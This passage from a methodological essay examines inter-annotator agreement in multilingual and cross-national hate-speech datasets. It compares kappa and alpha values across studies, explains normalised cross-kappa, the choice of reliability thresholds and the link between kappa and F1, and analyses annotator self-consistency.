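The keywords made the choice easier still. Many were strong swear words, such as "shithead" in English and *hijo de puta* (son of a bitch) in Spanish. Others, such as "support" and *gracias* (thank you), were meant to find harmless tweets. An annotator who looked only for swear words would probably have labelled most of the tweets correctly. The researchers also kept only 10,193 of the 58,000 tweets they collected, which would have raised kappa further if they tended to drop unclear ones.

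Finally, the annotators attended a joint training session, where they discussed insults such as the Urdu word for "dog", and met regularly to resolve discrepancies. The paper describes the labelling as independent, so these meetings may only have clarified the rules for later tweets. If annotators also changed earlier labels, the reported kappas partly measure agreement after discussion. The audit's kappas come from votes cast before any discussion.

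These causes overlap, so nobody can say how much each contributed. To find out, the 2025 annotators could annotate a few thousand random tweets under the audit's definition, without meeting in between. The verbal ratings also need careful reading, because the 2025 paper cites Landis and Koch but shifts their labels by one band, so 0.60 to 0.80 counts as "moderate". On that scale, the audit's 0.50 would be "fair".

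### What happens when every language has the same posts

Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) came much closer to a fair comparison in *Multi3Hate*. They produced the same 300 captioned memes in English, German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin. They left out memes that depended on wordplay, and native speakers corrected the machine translations in two rounds. Annotators from the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China then labelled the memes in their own language as hateful or not, using the same definition. The pool had 445 annotators, and at least five from each country labelled each meme.

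Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.39 in Mexico to 0.47 in the United States, a spread of 0.08, compared with a spread of 0.29 in the audit. With only 300 memes, each alpha is uncertain by about 0.06 either way, so the 0.08 spread could be mostly chance.

Three of the languages are also in the audit, which allows a direct comparison.

| Language | Fleiss' kappa in the audit | Alpha in Multi3Hate |
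|---|---|---|
| German | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| English | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Spanish | 0.36 | 0.39 |

The two studies' kappa values aren't directly comparable because the studies used different labels and material, but the gaps between languages are more informative. German is 0.20 above English in the audit but slightly below it in Multi3Hate, and its lead over Spanish shrinks from 0.26 in the audit to 0.06 in Multi3Hate. Most of the difference between these languages disappeared when the posts were the same across languages and the annotators came from a larger pool. This is good evidence that the audit's gaps come mainly from its particular tweets and annotation teams. However, translated memes without wordplay may also lack the slang that makes real Spanish tweets hard to label.

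Countries with similar alphas still disagreed with each other. The majority labels of two countries matched on 74% of the memes on average, and those of the United States and India on only 67%. Labels from groups that Bui and colleagues drew at random from all five countries' annotators matched on about 79%. To find out why Americans and Indians disagreed, they asked seven people with ties to both countries to explain individual cases. About 85% of the explanations concerned social norms, history, stereotypes or sensitivity towards minorities, and only 5% concerned language errors. Each country could therefore have a fairly consistent standard that differed from another country's, and researchers would have missed this if they had compared only the alphas.

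Multi3Hate can't separate the effect of language from that of country, because every American annotator read the English version and every Indian annotator read the Hindi one. The American and Indian labels might have differed just as much if both groups had read English.

### How to isolate language

When two languages have different kappas in a study like the audit, one team agreed less on its tweets than another team did on other tweets. This helps in deciding which labels to check first. The Spanish votes, with a kappa of 0.36, are worth checking before the German ones, whatever caused the gap. But the gap doesn't show that Spanish speakers have a less settled idea of hate speech, or that a new Spanish team would agree as little.

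To attribute a gap in kappa to language, researchers would have to use the same annotators as well as the same posts. They could recruit people fluent in both German and Spanish, for example, and divide them at random into two groups. The first group labels half the posts in German and the other half in Spanish, and the second group does the reverse. Both languages then have the same posts and annotators, and nobody sees the same post twice. Half the posts should be originally German and half originally Spanish, so that translation doesn't simplify the posts in only one language.

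If kappa was still clearly lower in Spanish, the cause would have to be the language or the translation, since the same people labelled the same content in both languages. With 1,000 posts, about half of them hateful, and three votes per version, the difference in kappa would be uncertain by roughly 0.06 either way. The experiment could easily detect a gap like the audit's 0.26 between German and Spanish, but not the 0.016 between Portuguese and Spanish. Bilinguals may judge insults differently from people who speak only one of the languages, so the study would need monolingual groups in each country for comparison.

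Translation is a poor option for researchers who care about local slang, because translators are more likely to lose slang than anything else. They could instead use original posts and choose sets with the same proportions of hateful, offensive and neutral posts in each language. A separate team should select the posts, because using the majority labels of the annotators being tested would favour hateful posts that those annotators had already agreed on, and kappa would be too high. Matching the proportions would remove most of the prevalence effect, but the Spanish posts might still be more ambiguous than the German ones. For someone building a Spanish classifier, that ambiguity is part of the task, so kappa on untranslated Spanish posts is more useful even though it can't isolate the effect of language.

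## Comparing annotators from different English-speaking countries

Each team in the audit labelled only its own country's tweets, so the country samples measure agreement within countries but not between them. To measure agreement between countries, researchers have to give the same posts to people from several countries, and a few have done so.

### Agreement within the audit's country teams

The table compares the kappas that Tonneau and colleagues report for the four country samples with those for the general English sample, which contains English tweets from anywhere in the world.

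| Sample | Hateful, offensive or neutral | Adult content | Scam | Violent or non-violent hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.641 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.39 (137 tweets) |
| India | 0.627 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.61 (294 tweets) |
| Nigeria | 0.525 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.48 (107 tweets) |
| Kenya | 0.505 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.49 (117 tweets) |
| English, worldwide | 0.422 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.66 (114 tweets) |

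(The last column shows Cohen's kappa for two annotators, and the others show Fleiss' kappa for three.)

On the main task, the four country kappas average 0.57, compared with 0.47 for the eight languages. India and the United States had the highest kappas and also the most hate in HateDay, where 1.7% of Indian tweets and 0.5% of American ones were hateful, compared with 0.3% in Nigeria and 0.2% in Kenya. With only four countries, this could easily be a coincidence, and the share of offensive tweets affects kappa more than the share of hateful ones.

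India ranks first or second in every column, so its annotators may have been unusually careful or its tweets unusually clear. Religious hate, mostly against Muslims, made up 41% of the hate in HateDay's Indian tweets, and repeated attacks on one target may be easier to recognise.

### The American and worldwide English teams

Agreement was 0.641 on the American sample and 0.422 on the worldwide English one. HateDay's English team was an American, a Nigerian and a German, while Tonneau and colleagues describe its United States team as two Americans and a German who had lived there for more than five years. If the same teams did the audit, the team with more mixed backgrounds agreed much less.

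This suggests that nationality matters, but the two teams also read different tweets. The worldwide sample includes slang and local references from dozens of countries, which would be hard for any three people to follow. It may also contain less abuse. If both teams recognised 85% of abusive tweets and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless ones, as in the earlier pilot example, kappa would be 0.42 if 2.4% of the tweets were abusive and 0.64 if 8% were. Prevalence alone could explain the gap, but only if abuse was more than three times as common in the American sample.

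The teams' make-up also does not fit a nationality effect neatly. Both teams included a German, and they differed mainly in that one had a Nigerian where the other had a second American. The Nigerian and Kenyan teams consisted entirely of citizens, yet both had lower kappas than the American team. The worldwide English sample had the higher kappa on scams and violent hate.

An easy check would be to calculate the English team's kappa on only the tweets whose authors gave an American location. If kappa stayed near 0.42, the foreign tweets could not be the reason for the low value, and the make-up of the team would become a much more likely explanation.

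### Violent and non-violent hate

The audit's second task was to sort hateful tweets into violent and non-violent. Tonneau and colleagues counted explicit calls for physical harm or extermination, and direct threats, as violent, and degrading or exclusionary attacks as non-violent. Annotators agreed less on the country samples than on the language samples, with an average kappa of 0.49 compared with 0.67. The American sample had the highest kappa of the country samples on the main task, but the lowest of all twelve samples on this one.

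Each of these kappas is imprecise because there were so few hateful tweets. If about a tenth of them were violent, two equally reliable pairs of annotators would produce a gap as large as the 0.27 between the American and worldwide English samples roughly one time in eight. The gap between the averages is less likely to be due to chance, since four kappas picked at random from the twelve would have an average as low as that of the four country kappas less than 2% of the time.

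If people from the same country generally agreed more with each other, the country teams should have had higher agreement on both tasks. On the second task, something more specific must have mattered at least as much, such as the kind of hate in each sample or the particular pair of annotators.

### The same posts in five countries

The CREHate dataset can be used to answer both questions. For this dataset, Lee and colleagues had annotators in five countries label the same 1,580 posts. Of these, 980 came from an existing, mostly American collection, and 150 each came from Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa. To find the local posts, Lee and colleagues asked residents for words that people there use against particular groups, then searched for those words on Reddit and the YouTube channels of news sites.

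Krippendorff's alpha among annotators from the same country was 0.462 in the United States, 0.425 in Britain, 0.408 in Australia, 0.351 in South Africa and 0.344 in Singapore. These values are based on individual annotators' labels, whereas the comparisons between countries use majority labels.

All five countries' majority labels matched on 56.2% of posts, and four of the five matched on another 25.5%. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% of posts on average. This average is higher than 56.2% because when one country differs from the other four, six of the ten pairs still agree. Australia and Britain agreed most often (83.7%), and Singapore and South Africa least often (74.0%).

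Pairs of countries agreed less often on the local posts (76% on average) than on the other posts, which were mostly American (80%). One British post used a slur for Travellers, and the majority of annotators from every country except Australia considered it hateful.

### Comparison with random groups

Two groups of five people will disagree about some posts even if they come from the same country. To find out how much disagreement to expect without any effect of nationality, Lee and colleagues ignored the annotators' countries and formed groups at random:

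1. For each post, they pooled the 25 votes from all five countries.
2. They drew two random groups of five votes and took the majority label of each.
3. They calculated how often the two labels matched across all 1,580 posts.
4. They repeated the procedure 100,000 times.

The random groups agreed on 81% of posts on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. If nationality made no difference, the agreement rates for most pairs of countries should fall within about two standard deviations of that average.

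| Pair | Agreement | Standard deviations from the random average |
|---|---|---|
| Australia and Britain | 83.7% | +3.2 |
| United States and Britain | about 82% | +1.8 |
| Average of all ten pairs | 78.8% | −2.6 |
| Britain and Singapore | about 77% | −5.0 |
| South Africa and Singapore | 74.0% | −8.4 |

Annotators from different countries clearly disagree more than random groups of annotators do, but the average difference is small. Two countries disagreed on 21.2% of posts on average, and two random groups disagreed on about 19%. Roughly nine tenths of the disagreement between countries would therefore be expected between random groups too.

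Most of the disagreement behind the 56.2% figure is also ordinary disagreement between small groups rather than cultural difference. As a rough model, suppose each post has its own probability of receiving a hateful vote, which is the same for every annotator. If pairs of random groups agree on 81% of posts, five such groups would all agree on about 61%.

The effect is larger for Singapore and South Africa, which disagreed on 26% of posts, seven percentage points more than random groups. But annotators within each country also agreed with one another least, which by itself makes their majority labels less stable.

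### Correcting for disagreement within each country

The measure in *Cross-replication Reliability* separates these two causes. It starts with cross-kappa, which works like Cohen's kappa except that every pair contains one annotator from each group. If three Kenyans and three Americans label a post, they form nine such pairs. Cross-kappa is then:

κₓ = 1 − (observed disagreement between the groups) / (disagreement expected by chance)

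Expected disagreement comes from pairing each annotator's labels with the other group's labels on randomly chosen posts. This accounts for groups using the labels at different rates, as annotators from two countries easily might.

Cross-kappa is low whenever annotators within either group disagree a lot, even if the two groups have the same standard. The second step corrects for this by dividing by the geometric mean of the two groups' own agreement:

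normalised κₓ = κₓ / √(agreement within group 1 × agreement within group 2)

A normalised value near 1 means that the groups tend to find the same posts hateful, and that annotators from different groups disagree about as much as annotators within the same group.

With the CREHate alphas, the divisor is 0.35 for Singapore and South Africa and 0.42 for Australia and Britain. If cross-kappa were 0.28 for both pairs, the normalised value would be 0.81 for Singapore and South Africa but 0.67 for Australia and Britain, so Australian and British annotators' standards would differ more. Lee and colleagues do not report cross-kappa, but anyone with the individual votes could calculate it.

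The rough model predicts that if Singapore and South Africa applied the same standard, given their actual alphas, their majority labels would agree on about 79% of posts. They agreed on 74%, which was seven percentage points below random groups. Disagreement within the two countries would then explain about two of those points, and different standards would explain the other five. For Australia and Britain, the model predicts 82%, slightly below the actual 83.7%, so there is no sign of different standards.

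Majority labels become more stable with more votes, so those from two countries would probably match more often with 15 annotators per country than with five, even if nobody changed their mind. Cross-kappa doesn't depend on the number of annotators in this way, which is another advantage over comparing majority labels.

The normalised value is unreliable when agreement within either group is close to zero, because a small change in the divisor then changes the result a lot. Any habit that a whole group shares also counts as part of that group's standard, so if all the annotators in one country misread the same slang, their mistake affects the value in the same way as a considered difference of opinion.

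### Reasons for disagreement in CREHate

The five majority labels differed on 692 posts. Two of the researchers coded the likely reason for disagreement in a sample of 400. They attributed 44.3% of these disagreements to ambiguity, 37.5% to subjectivity, and most of the rest to missing information. Sarcasm was the most common specific reason, followed by "personal bias" on divisive topics and then swearing.

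These reasons do not explain why countries differ, since sarcasm and divisive topics also cause disagreement among people from the same country. The researchers also inferred the reasons from the posts without asking the annotators, and at first agreed on them only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.56).

The role of local knowledge is clearer in posts that some readers lack the background to understand. One post joked about the repeal of "377A", which makes little sense to a reader who doesn't know that this was Singapore's law against sex between men.

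A bigger problem is that Lee and colleagues recruited annotators through different platforms: Prolific for Australia, Britain and South Africa, Amazon Mechanical Turk for the United States, and Tictag for Singapore. Platforms attract different people and may encourage different levels of care. British and American annotators still agreed more often than random groups did. But the two pairs of countries with the lowest agreement both include Singapore, and nobody can separate the effect of being Singaporean from that of working on Tictag. The three pairs of countries whose annotators came from Prolific provide a fairer test.

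There is some evidence that the Singaporean labels differed systematically and were not just noisier. Lee and colleagues compared each country's labels with those of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. On posts where a country's own annotators were unanimous, GPT-4 matched 95% of the American labels but only 87% of the Singaporean ones. Noise should affect unanimous labels much less, so this points to a different standard, though it could still be Tictag's and not Singapore's. (The unanimous posts were also not the same in both countries.)

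### Memes on a single platform

Multi3Hate contains 300 memes, which annotators in five countries labelled in their own languages. Bui and colleagues recruited all the annotators through Prolific, which removes the problem of comparing annotators from different platforms. Alpha within countries ranged from 0.39 to 0.47, close to the CREHate values.

Pairs of countries agreed on 74% of the memes and random groups on 79%, so about four fifths of the disagreement between countries would have appeared between random groups too. This is a smaller proportion than in CREHate. The United States and India agreed on 67%, almost six standard deviations below the random average. In the rough model, two groups with the same standard and these two countries' alphas would agree on about 83%, so unstable majority labels can explain only about half of the disagreement between the two countries.

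Some of that gap comes from a difference in strictness. The American majority labelled 51% of the memes as hateful and the Indian majority 60%, so they disagreed on at least 9%. Agreement also varied by topic. Countries agreed on 78% of the memes about religion but on 61% of those about transgender people. The United States and China agreed on only 42% of the memes about transgender people. This was one of 15 topics, so its figures probably rest on a few dozen memes at most.

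The seven people who explained the disagreements between American and Indian annotators mostly gave cultural reasons. But Bui and colleagues had chosen people with ties to both cultures and shown them only memes on which the two groups disagreed. People in that position will naturally look for a cultural explanation, even when replacing a few annotators would have reversed the disagreement.

Three pairs of countries, all including Germany, did not agree significantly less than random groups. Germans and Americans agreed on 78% of the memes, almost exactly the average for pairs of English-speaking countries in CREHate. The memes and CREHate's posts are too different for a close comparison, but a shared language isn't necessary for this much agreement.

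### Fact-checkers in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya

Crowdworkers may not know much about the groups that people in their country attack. Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues (2022) therefore worked with 13 independent fact-checkers in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya for *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech*. The fact-checkers collected 20,297 passages from social media and messaging groups and labelled them as derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous. A second fact-checker from the same country labelled some of the passages again. The resulting dataset, XtremeSpeech, contains no neutral posts.

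| Country | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa, type of speech | Cohen's kappa, target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 68% | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Kenya | 58% | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| India | 40% | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Brazil | 86% | 0.08 | 0.62 |

Brazil has the highest raw agreement and the lowest kappa because 93% of its passages were derogatory. India's labels were fairly balanced, and its kappa was only 0.11 because the fact-checkers disagreed on most passages, although they nearly always agreed on who the target was.

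Local expertise did not guarantee agreement on the type of speech. Two annotators agreed on the "dangerous" label in only 19% of cases. This may be partly because the definition of "dangerous" requires a speaker with a high degree of influence over the audience. The second fact-checker saw only the text of the passage and often could not judge the speaker's influence.

The audit also includes India and Kenya, with kappas of 0.63 and 0.51. The values in XtremeSpeech are much lower because the task was harder. Its fact-checkers sorted only abusive posts, with no easy neutral ones. Neither set of kappas measures how well Indians or Kenyans agree about hate speech in general.

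The Kenyan fact-checkers also disagreed about which groups the rules protected. One regarded the Kikuyu and Kalenjin as ethnic minorities because political disputes often set them against everyone else. The other did not, because both groups are large and well represented in positions of power. After discussing it, the team added a new target label, "large ethnic group", and relabelled the affected passages. If a project's guidelines refer only to "minorities", even two annotators of the same nationality can disagree about which groups count.

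Fact-checkers in XtremeSpeech labelled only passages from their own country, so the dataset cannot be used to measure agreement between countries. Maronikolakis and colleagues trained classifiers on one country's labels and tested them on another's, with generally poor results. Even among English passages, a classifier trained on Indian data identified none of the dangerous Kenyan ones, while one trained on Kenyan data scored 74.5 out of 100 on them. Differences in labelling standards could explain this gap, but so could differences in topics, names and slang.

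### How much nationality explains

The best evidence for a nationality effect is that, in CREHate, labels from countries with more similar cultural norms agreed more often (agreement had a correlation of −0.66 with an index of cultural distance). However, the ten pairs come from only five countries, and Singapore's low agreement could account for much of the correlation. Multi3Hate, which does not have the platform problem, found large differences between some countries.

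Recent studies of individual annotators suggest that labels depend far more on the post than on who annotates it. In a statistical model of sexism labels in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variance. The annotators' demographics and random error together accounted for the remaining 8%. Gender and age had no significant effect.

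In the same model, however, annotators from Africa were much less likely to label tweets as sexist (odds ratio 0.06). If the comparison group labelled a tweet sexist half the time, African annotators would do so only about 6% of the time. These results are compatible because most tweets are clear-cut. If the comparison group labelled a tweet sexist 99.9% of the time, African annotators would still do so about 98% of the time. An annotator's background can therefore determine the label of a borderline post while hardly affecting the dataset as a whole.

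An annotator's background can also raise toxicity ratings on some posts and lower them on others. *Who and What?* (2026) describes earlier evidence on demographics as mixed and cites a study in which conservative annotators rated anti-Black statements as less toxic than other annotators did, but rated posts in African American English as more toxic. These two differences could cancel out in an average over all posts and make political views seem irrelevant.

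*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) examines posts that divide annotators into opposing camps. Annotators' ethnicity was linked to such splits in toxicity and hate-speech labels in all but one of the datasets. Nationality may partly stand in for ethnicity, religion or political views, all of which vary within countries. Lee and colleagues suggest comparing, for example, Singapore's Chinese, Malay and Indian populations.

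The instructions may also affect how much annotators from different countries disagree. CREHate and Multi3Hate gave annotators the United Nations' definition of hate speech and some examples. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, annotators with a short definition agreed no better than those with none. National differences may therefore be largest when people have to rely on their own opinions, and a detailed rulebook could reduce them. Nobody has tested this by giving annotators in several countries the same posts and the same long rulebook.

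On this evidence, nationality probably has a modest effect on most labels and a large one for some pairs of countries and some topics. It does not explain the differences between the audit's country kappas well, because those kappas do not measure nationality's effect on labels.

### Recording where annotators come from

Researchers could use existing datasets to compare annotators from different English-speaking countries if they knew where the annotators came from. *From Languages to Geographies* surveys 75 hate-speech datasets in eight languages. None of the English datasets made from real posts gave the geographical origin of both the posts and the annotators. Most named only the crowdsourcing platform, whose workers may live almost anywhere. For Spanish and Arabic, about two thirds of the datasets gave both origins, and these at least partly matched.

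*Web(er) of Hate* (2025) surveys hate-speech datasets and reports that 78 of them, more than half, give no information about annotators' demographics. Only 18 give a location or nationality. These gaps can hide mismatches between annotators and the text they label. In a widely used collection of English tweets by Founta and colleagues, 48% of the crowdworkers were from Venezuela, and few of them would have known the local meaning of an insult from Lagos or Glasgow.

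A project should record at least the nationality, country of residence and recruitment platform of each annotator, and link them to the individual votes through an anonymous code. Country of residence needs a separate field because of cases like the German annotator in the American team. If teams are small, the project may have to publish broader categories so that nobody can identify the annotators.

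The audit's teams could also answer the second question with fairly little extra labelling by exchanging tweets. The American, Indian, Nigerian, Kenyan and worldwide English samples could each contribute 400 tweets, with a larger share of hateful and offensive ones than in the full sample. Each team would label the 1,600 tweets it had not seen, for a total of 24,000 new labels, or about 1.5% of the number in the audit. Normalised cross-kappa would show which teams had different standards. If the Kenyan and American teams each agreed well on their own country's tweets but poorly on the other's, unfamiliar references would be the likely cause. If the worldwide English team still had the lowest kappa when all five teams labelled the same tweets, its mix of nationalities would be a much better explanation than it is now.

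## Reading a moderate or substantial kappa

Researchers usually report a kappa with an adjective. *Detecting and Monitoring Hate Speech in Twitter* (2019), for example, gives an average kappa of 0.588 and calls this moderate agreement, as Tonneau and colleagues do for 0.50. Most researchers still use the terms that Landis and Koch proposed in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, set stricter limits, and both 0.588 and 0.50 fall below them.

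| Kappa or alpha | Landis and Koch's name | Krippendorff's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | poor | too low |
| 0.00–0.20 | slight | too low |
| 0.21–0.40 | fair | too low |
| 0.41–0.60 | moderate | too low |
| 0.61–0.80 | substantial | too low below 0.667, then good enough for tentative conclusions |
| 0.81–1.00 | almost perfect | usually good enough |

Statistics How To's *Krippendorff’s Alpha Reliability Estimate* quotes Krippendorff's 2004 advice that researchers customarily require an alpha of at least 0.800, and that 0.667 is "the lowest conceivable limit" for tentative conclusions. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, part of the manual for a text-analysis program, adds that researchers should be even stricter if their results could endanger someone's life.

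All twelve of the audit's kappas are below 0.667, including the Turkish one, which Landis and Koch would call substantial. The two conventions conflict because they have different purposes. Landis and Koch wanted consistent words for describing levels of agreement and set no pass mark, so "moderate" on their scale does not mean "acceptable". Krippendorff's limits are minimums for drawing conclusions from the data.

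### Where the numbers came from

Landis and Koch introduced their scale to discuss one example. Two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, had sorted the same patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They chose the same class for 43% of the 149 Winnipeg patients and 48% of the 69 New Orleans patients, with kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30. Landis and Koch called their divisions "clearly arbitrary" but useful as benchmarks for this example.

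Krippendorff's limit of 0.8 comes from content analysis, in which researchers code texts and look for relationships between the codes. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace it to his 1980 remark that correlations between two coded variables tended to be insignificant when reliability was below 0.8. They consider the limit irrelevant to training classifiers, which learn from the labels and tolerate random errors much better than patterned ones.

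Researchers can describe the same value differently. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff's *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (2007), five observers rated how newspaper articles portrayed an election challenger, on a four-step scale from sure loser to likely winner. Ordinal alpha was 0.76, which is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, but Hayes and Krippendorff call it modest.

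Hayes and Krippendorff prefer to choose a minimum acceptable alpha and estimate the probability that the true alpha is below it. In their example, that probability was about 1% for a minimum of 0.70 and 95% for a minimum of 0.80. They resampled pairs of judgements instead of whole articles, so these figures are probably too close to 0% and 100%. Researchers still have to justify the minimum they choose, because the estimate is only as useful as that choice.

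The right minimum depends on the use, as the University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* points out. For example, the audit's scam labels had an average kappa of only 0.25 across languages, but Tonneau and colleagues needed them mainly to test whether Twitter removed scams more often than hate speech. They repeated the test with three definitions of a scam, ranging from tweets that one annotator had flagged to tweets that all three had flagged. Twitter removed scams much more often under every definition, so the labels were good enough for that conclusion. They would be a poor basis for a scam filter, which has to be right about individual tweets.

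### From an adjective to a probability

Plain-language explanations of kappa are often wrong. Two annotators who tossed coins would have an alpha of about 0, not the 0.500 that ATLAS.ti compares to tossing a coin. For a single label, an exact alternative is the probability that a second annotator marks a post as hateful if the first one did.

Let q be the share of all labels that are "hateful", and b the share of annotator pairs in which both chose "hateful". If one annotator labels an item "hateful", the probability that a second does too is s = b/q.

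In a share 2(q − b) of pairs, exactly one annotator chose hateful. If annotators assigned labels at random, that share would be 2q(1 − q). The category kappa is one minus the ratio of the two:

κ = 1 − 2(q − b) / [2q(1 − q)] = 1 − (1 − s) / (1 − q)

Solving for s gives:

s = q + κ(1 − q)

The second annotator would match with probability q by chance alone, and kappa is the fraction of the remaining 1 − q that the annotators' agreement adds to q. With a category kappa of 0.50 and a q of 6%, the probability of a match is 0.06 + 0.50 × 0.94, or 53%. For a rarer label, the probability is nearly equal to kappa because q adds almost nothing.

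The formula matches the earlier example with ten posts. The hateful label had a q of 0.133 and a category kappa of 0.71, so the formula gives an s of 0.75. In the example, all three annotators labelled post 10 hateful, and only one labelled post 9 hateful. Comparing each of these four labels with the other two annotators' labels on the same post gives eight comparisons, of which six, or 75%, match.

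This probability is also the F1 score of one annotator measured against another. F1 is the usual score for classifiers on a rare label. It combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are correct) and recall (the share of correct posts that are flagged), and equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the true positives, false positives and false negatives. If one annotator's labels serve as the truth, the true positives are the pairs in which both chose hateful, a share b. The false positives and false negatives together are the pairs in which only one did, a share 2(q − b). So:

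F1 = 2b / [2b + 2(q − b)] = b/q = s

With three annotators, the equality is exact if F1 is calculated from the summed counts for all three pairs. Medical researchers already use F1 to compare experts. *Sleep spindle alterations in patients with Parkinson's disease* reports F1 and Cohen's kappa for ten pairs of experts who marked short bursts of brain activity in sleep recordings. For hate speech, F1 allows a classifier to be compared with a human annotator. If s is 53%, a classifier that scores 0.53 against one annotator's hateful labels reproduces them as well as a second annotator would.

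The formula requires the category kappa, and using a three-way kappa instead can give a badly wrong answer. When one vote on post 10 changed, the three-way kappa fell to 0.51 and the hateful share to 10%. Putting those numbers into the formula gives 56%. The true probability was 33%, which is what the formula gives with the hateful category's kappa of 0.26.

### Comparing 0.36, 0.50 and 0.65

The table shows how often a second annotator would repeat a label at three values of its category kappa.

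| Share of labels in the category | Kappa 0.36 | Kappa 0.50 | Kappa 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 36% | 50% | 65% |
| 6% | 40% | 53% | 67% |
| 40% | 62% | 70% | 79% |
| 94% | 96% | 97% | 98% |

For a rare label, a second annotator would disagree with nearly two thirds of the labels at a kappa of 0.36, compared with about one third at 0.65. For a label as common as "neutral" on Twitter, a second annotator nearly always agrees, even at a kappa of 0.36.

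The audit's kappas range from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. They measure agreement across three labels (hateful, offensive and neutral), so they do not show how often a second annotator would repeat a hateful label. They can be used to estimate roughly how often a second annotator would repeat a label of either hateful or offensive, because when most tweets are neutral, a three-way kappa is close to the kappa for neutral against everything else. If 6% of labels in each language were hateful or offensive, a second annotator would also have chosen one of those two labels for a tweet that the first had marked as either about 40% of the time in Spanish and about two thirds of the time in Turkish.

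Even the right category kappa doesn't show how the votes were distributed across posts. Suppose three annotators label 10,000 posts and use the hateful label 60 times in total. They might all agree on 10 posts and give one hateful vote to each of 30 others, or they might give exactly two hateful votes to each of 30 posts. The category kappa is 0.50 in both cases, but a majority vote finds 10 hateful posts in the first and 30 in the second. The first pattern looks like a small core of obvious hate plus many isolated votes. In the second, every hateful post has one dissenter, and it matters a great deal whether that is always the same person.

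### Five kinds of disagreement in one number

Kappa treats all mismatches between two labels the same, whether they come from annotators' mistakes or unclear guidelines. The audit's definition protects nationality but does not mention immigration status, so annotators could easily disagree about an attack on "migrants" unless their codebook covers this case.

Some posts lack the context needed to judge whether they are hateful. The audit's annotators saw only the text of each tweet, without any attached images. "Send them all back" could be about refugees or a faulty batch of shoes, and a picture might make clear which. Other posts stay ambiguous even with full context, because the writer may or may not have been joking.

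Finally, annotators may understand a post in the same way and still judge it differently, and paying closer attention would not remove that kind of disagreement. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap et al., 2022) asked people about their beliefs as well as the toxicity of posts. Like the conservative annotators mentioned earlier, those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more lenient towards anti-Black language and stricter towards African American English.

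Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, points out that each person's own inconsistency also lowers agreement between people. Someone who would label the same post differently next week can't agree reliably with anybody else. To separate this inconsistency from disagreement between annotators, researchers have to show annotators the same posts twice.

### Do annotators agree with themselves?

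In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) had native German speakers who were fluent in English label 96 posts as hateful or not, half in English and half in German. At least two weeks later, the annotators labelled the same posts again, half of them in the other language. The analysis covers the 22 people who finished both rounds and passed every attention check.

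On average, the annotators repeated their own label only 74.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49. Individual rates ranged from 20% to 92%. The lowest rate is far below what coin-tossing would produce, so something besides indecision must have gone wrong. Without that person, the average would still be only about 77%. Agreement between different annotators was 64.2%, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.28.

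These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement came from inconsistency. Suppose two people call a certain post hateful with probabilities p₁ and p₂ each time they see it. Their chance of disagreeing with each other is p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂. A person who labels the post twice has a 2p(1 − p) chance of contradicting themselves. The two people's chance of disagreeing equals the average of their chances of self-contradiction plus (p₁ − p₂)², which reflects the stable difference between them.

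In the study, annotators disagreed with each other on 35.8% of posts and with their own earlier labels on 25.5%. This suggests that about 70% of the disagreement between annotators came from inconsistency and the rest from stable differences. The share from inconsistency could be higher, because annotators who remembered their first answers would look more consistent than they were.

Annotators repeated 76.9% of their labels when the language changed and 72.3% when it stayed the same, so changing the language did not make them less consistent. They also agreed with each other about equally in the two languages, with kappas of 0.29 for English and 0.27 for German. This small version of the bilingual experiment described earlier gives no sign that German posts are much harder to label than English ones, but with 96 posts, all translated from English, it could not have detected a modest difference.

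Abercrombie and colleagues gave their annotators only a short definition and one example of each label, so trained annotators with a full codebook should be more consistent. In an earlier study they cite, closely supervised experts labelling abusive language had a kappa of 0.89 with their own earlier labels. The audit's annotators were probably in between, but Tonneau and colleagues do not report repeat labels, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement behind the 0.50 comes from individual annotators labelling inconsistently.

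### Finding the cause

A team with a moderate kappa can use its existing votes to find where annotators disagree. It should first check the kappa for each category to see which labels have low agreement, then build a confusion table to see which labels annotators mix up. For each pair of labels, the table compares the number of annotator pairs who split that way with the number expected by chance. The table below covers the original ten posts.

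| Labels | Pairs who split this way | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and neutral | 4 | 9.6 |
| Hateful and offensive | 2 | 2.1 |
| Hateful and neutral | 0 | 4.8 |

Annotators split most often between offensive and neutral, but less than half as often as chance would produce. They split between hateful and offensive about as often as expected by chance. Ten posts are too few to prove anything, but in a large dataset this pattern would mean that the line between hateful and offensive needs attention first, even though it causes fewer disputes.

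The next step is to calculate kappa separately for different kinds of posts, including replies, popular tweets and each major topic. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, describes four annotators who rated the coherence of a computer character's replies. Alpha was 0.79 both overall and for on-topic replies, but only 0.10 for evasive, off-topic replies, which made up half the data. The overall alpha stayed high because the annotators could tell the two kinds of reply apart. A hate-speech dataset could have a similar problem if annotators easily separated football insults from weather reports but could not agree on which insults were hateful.

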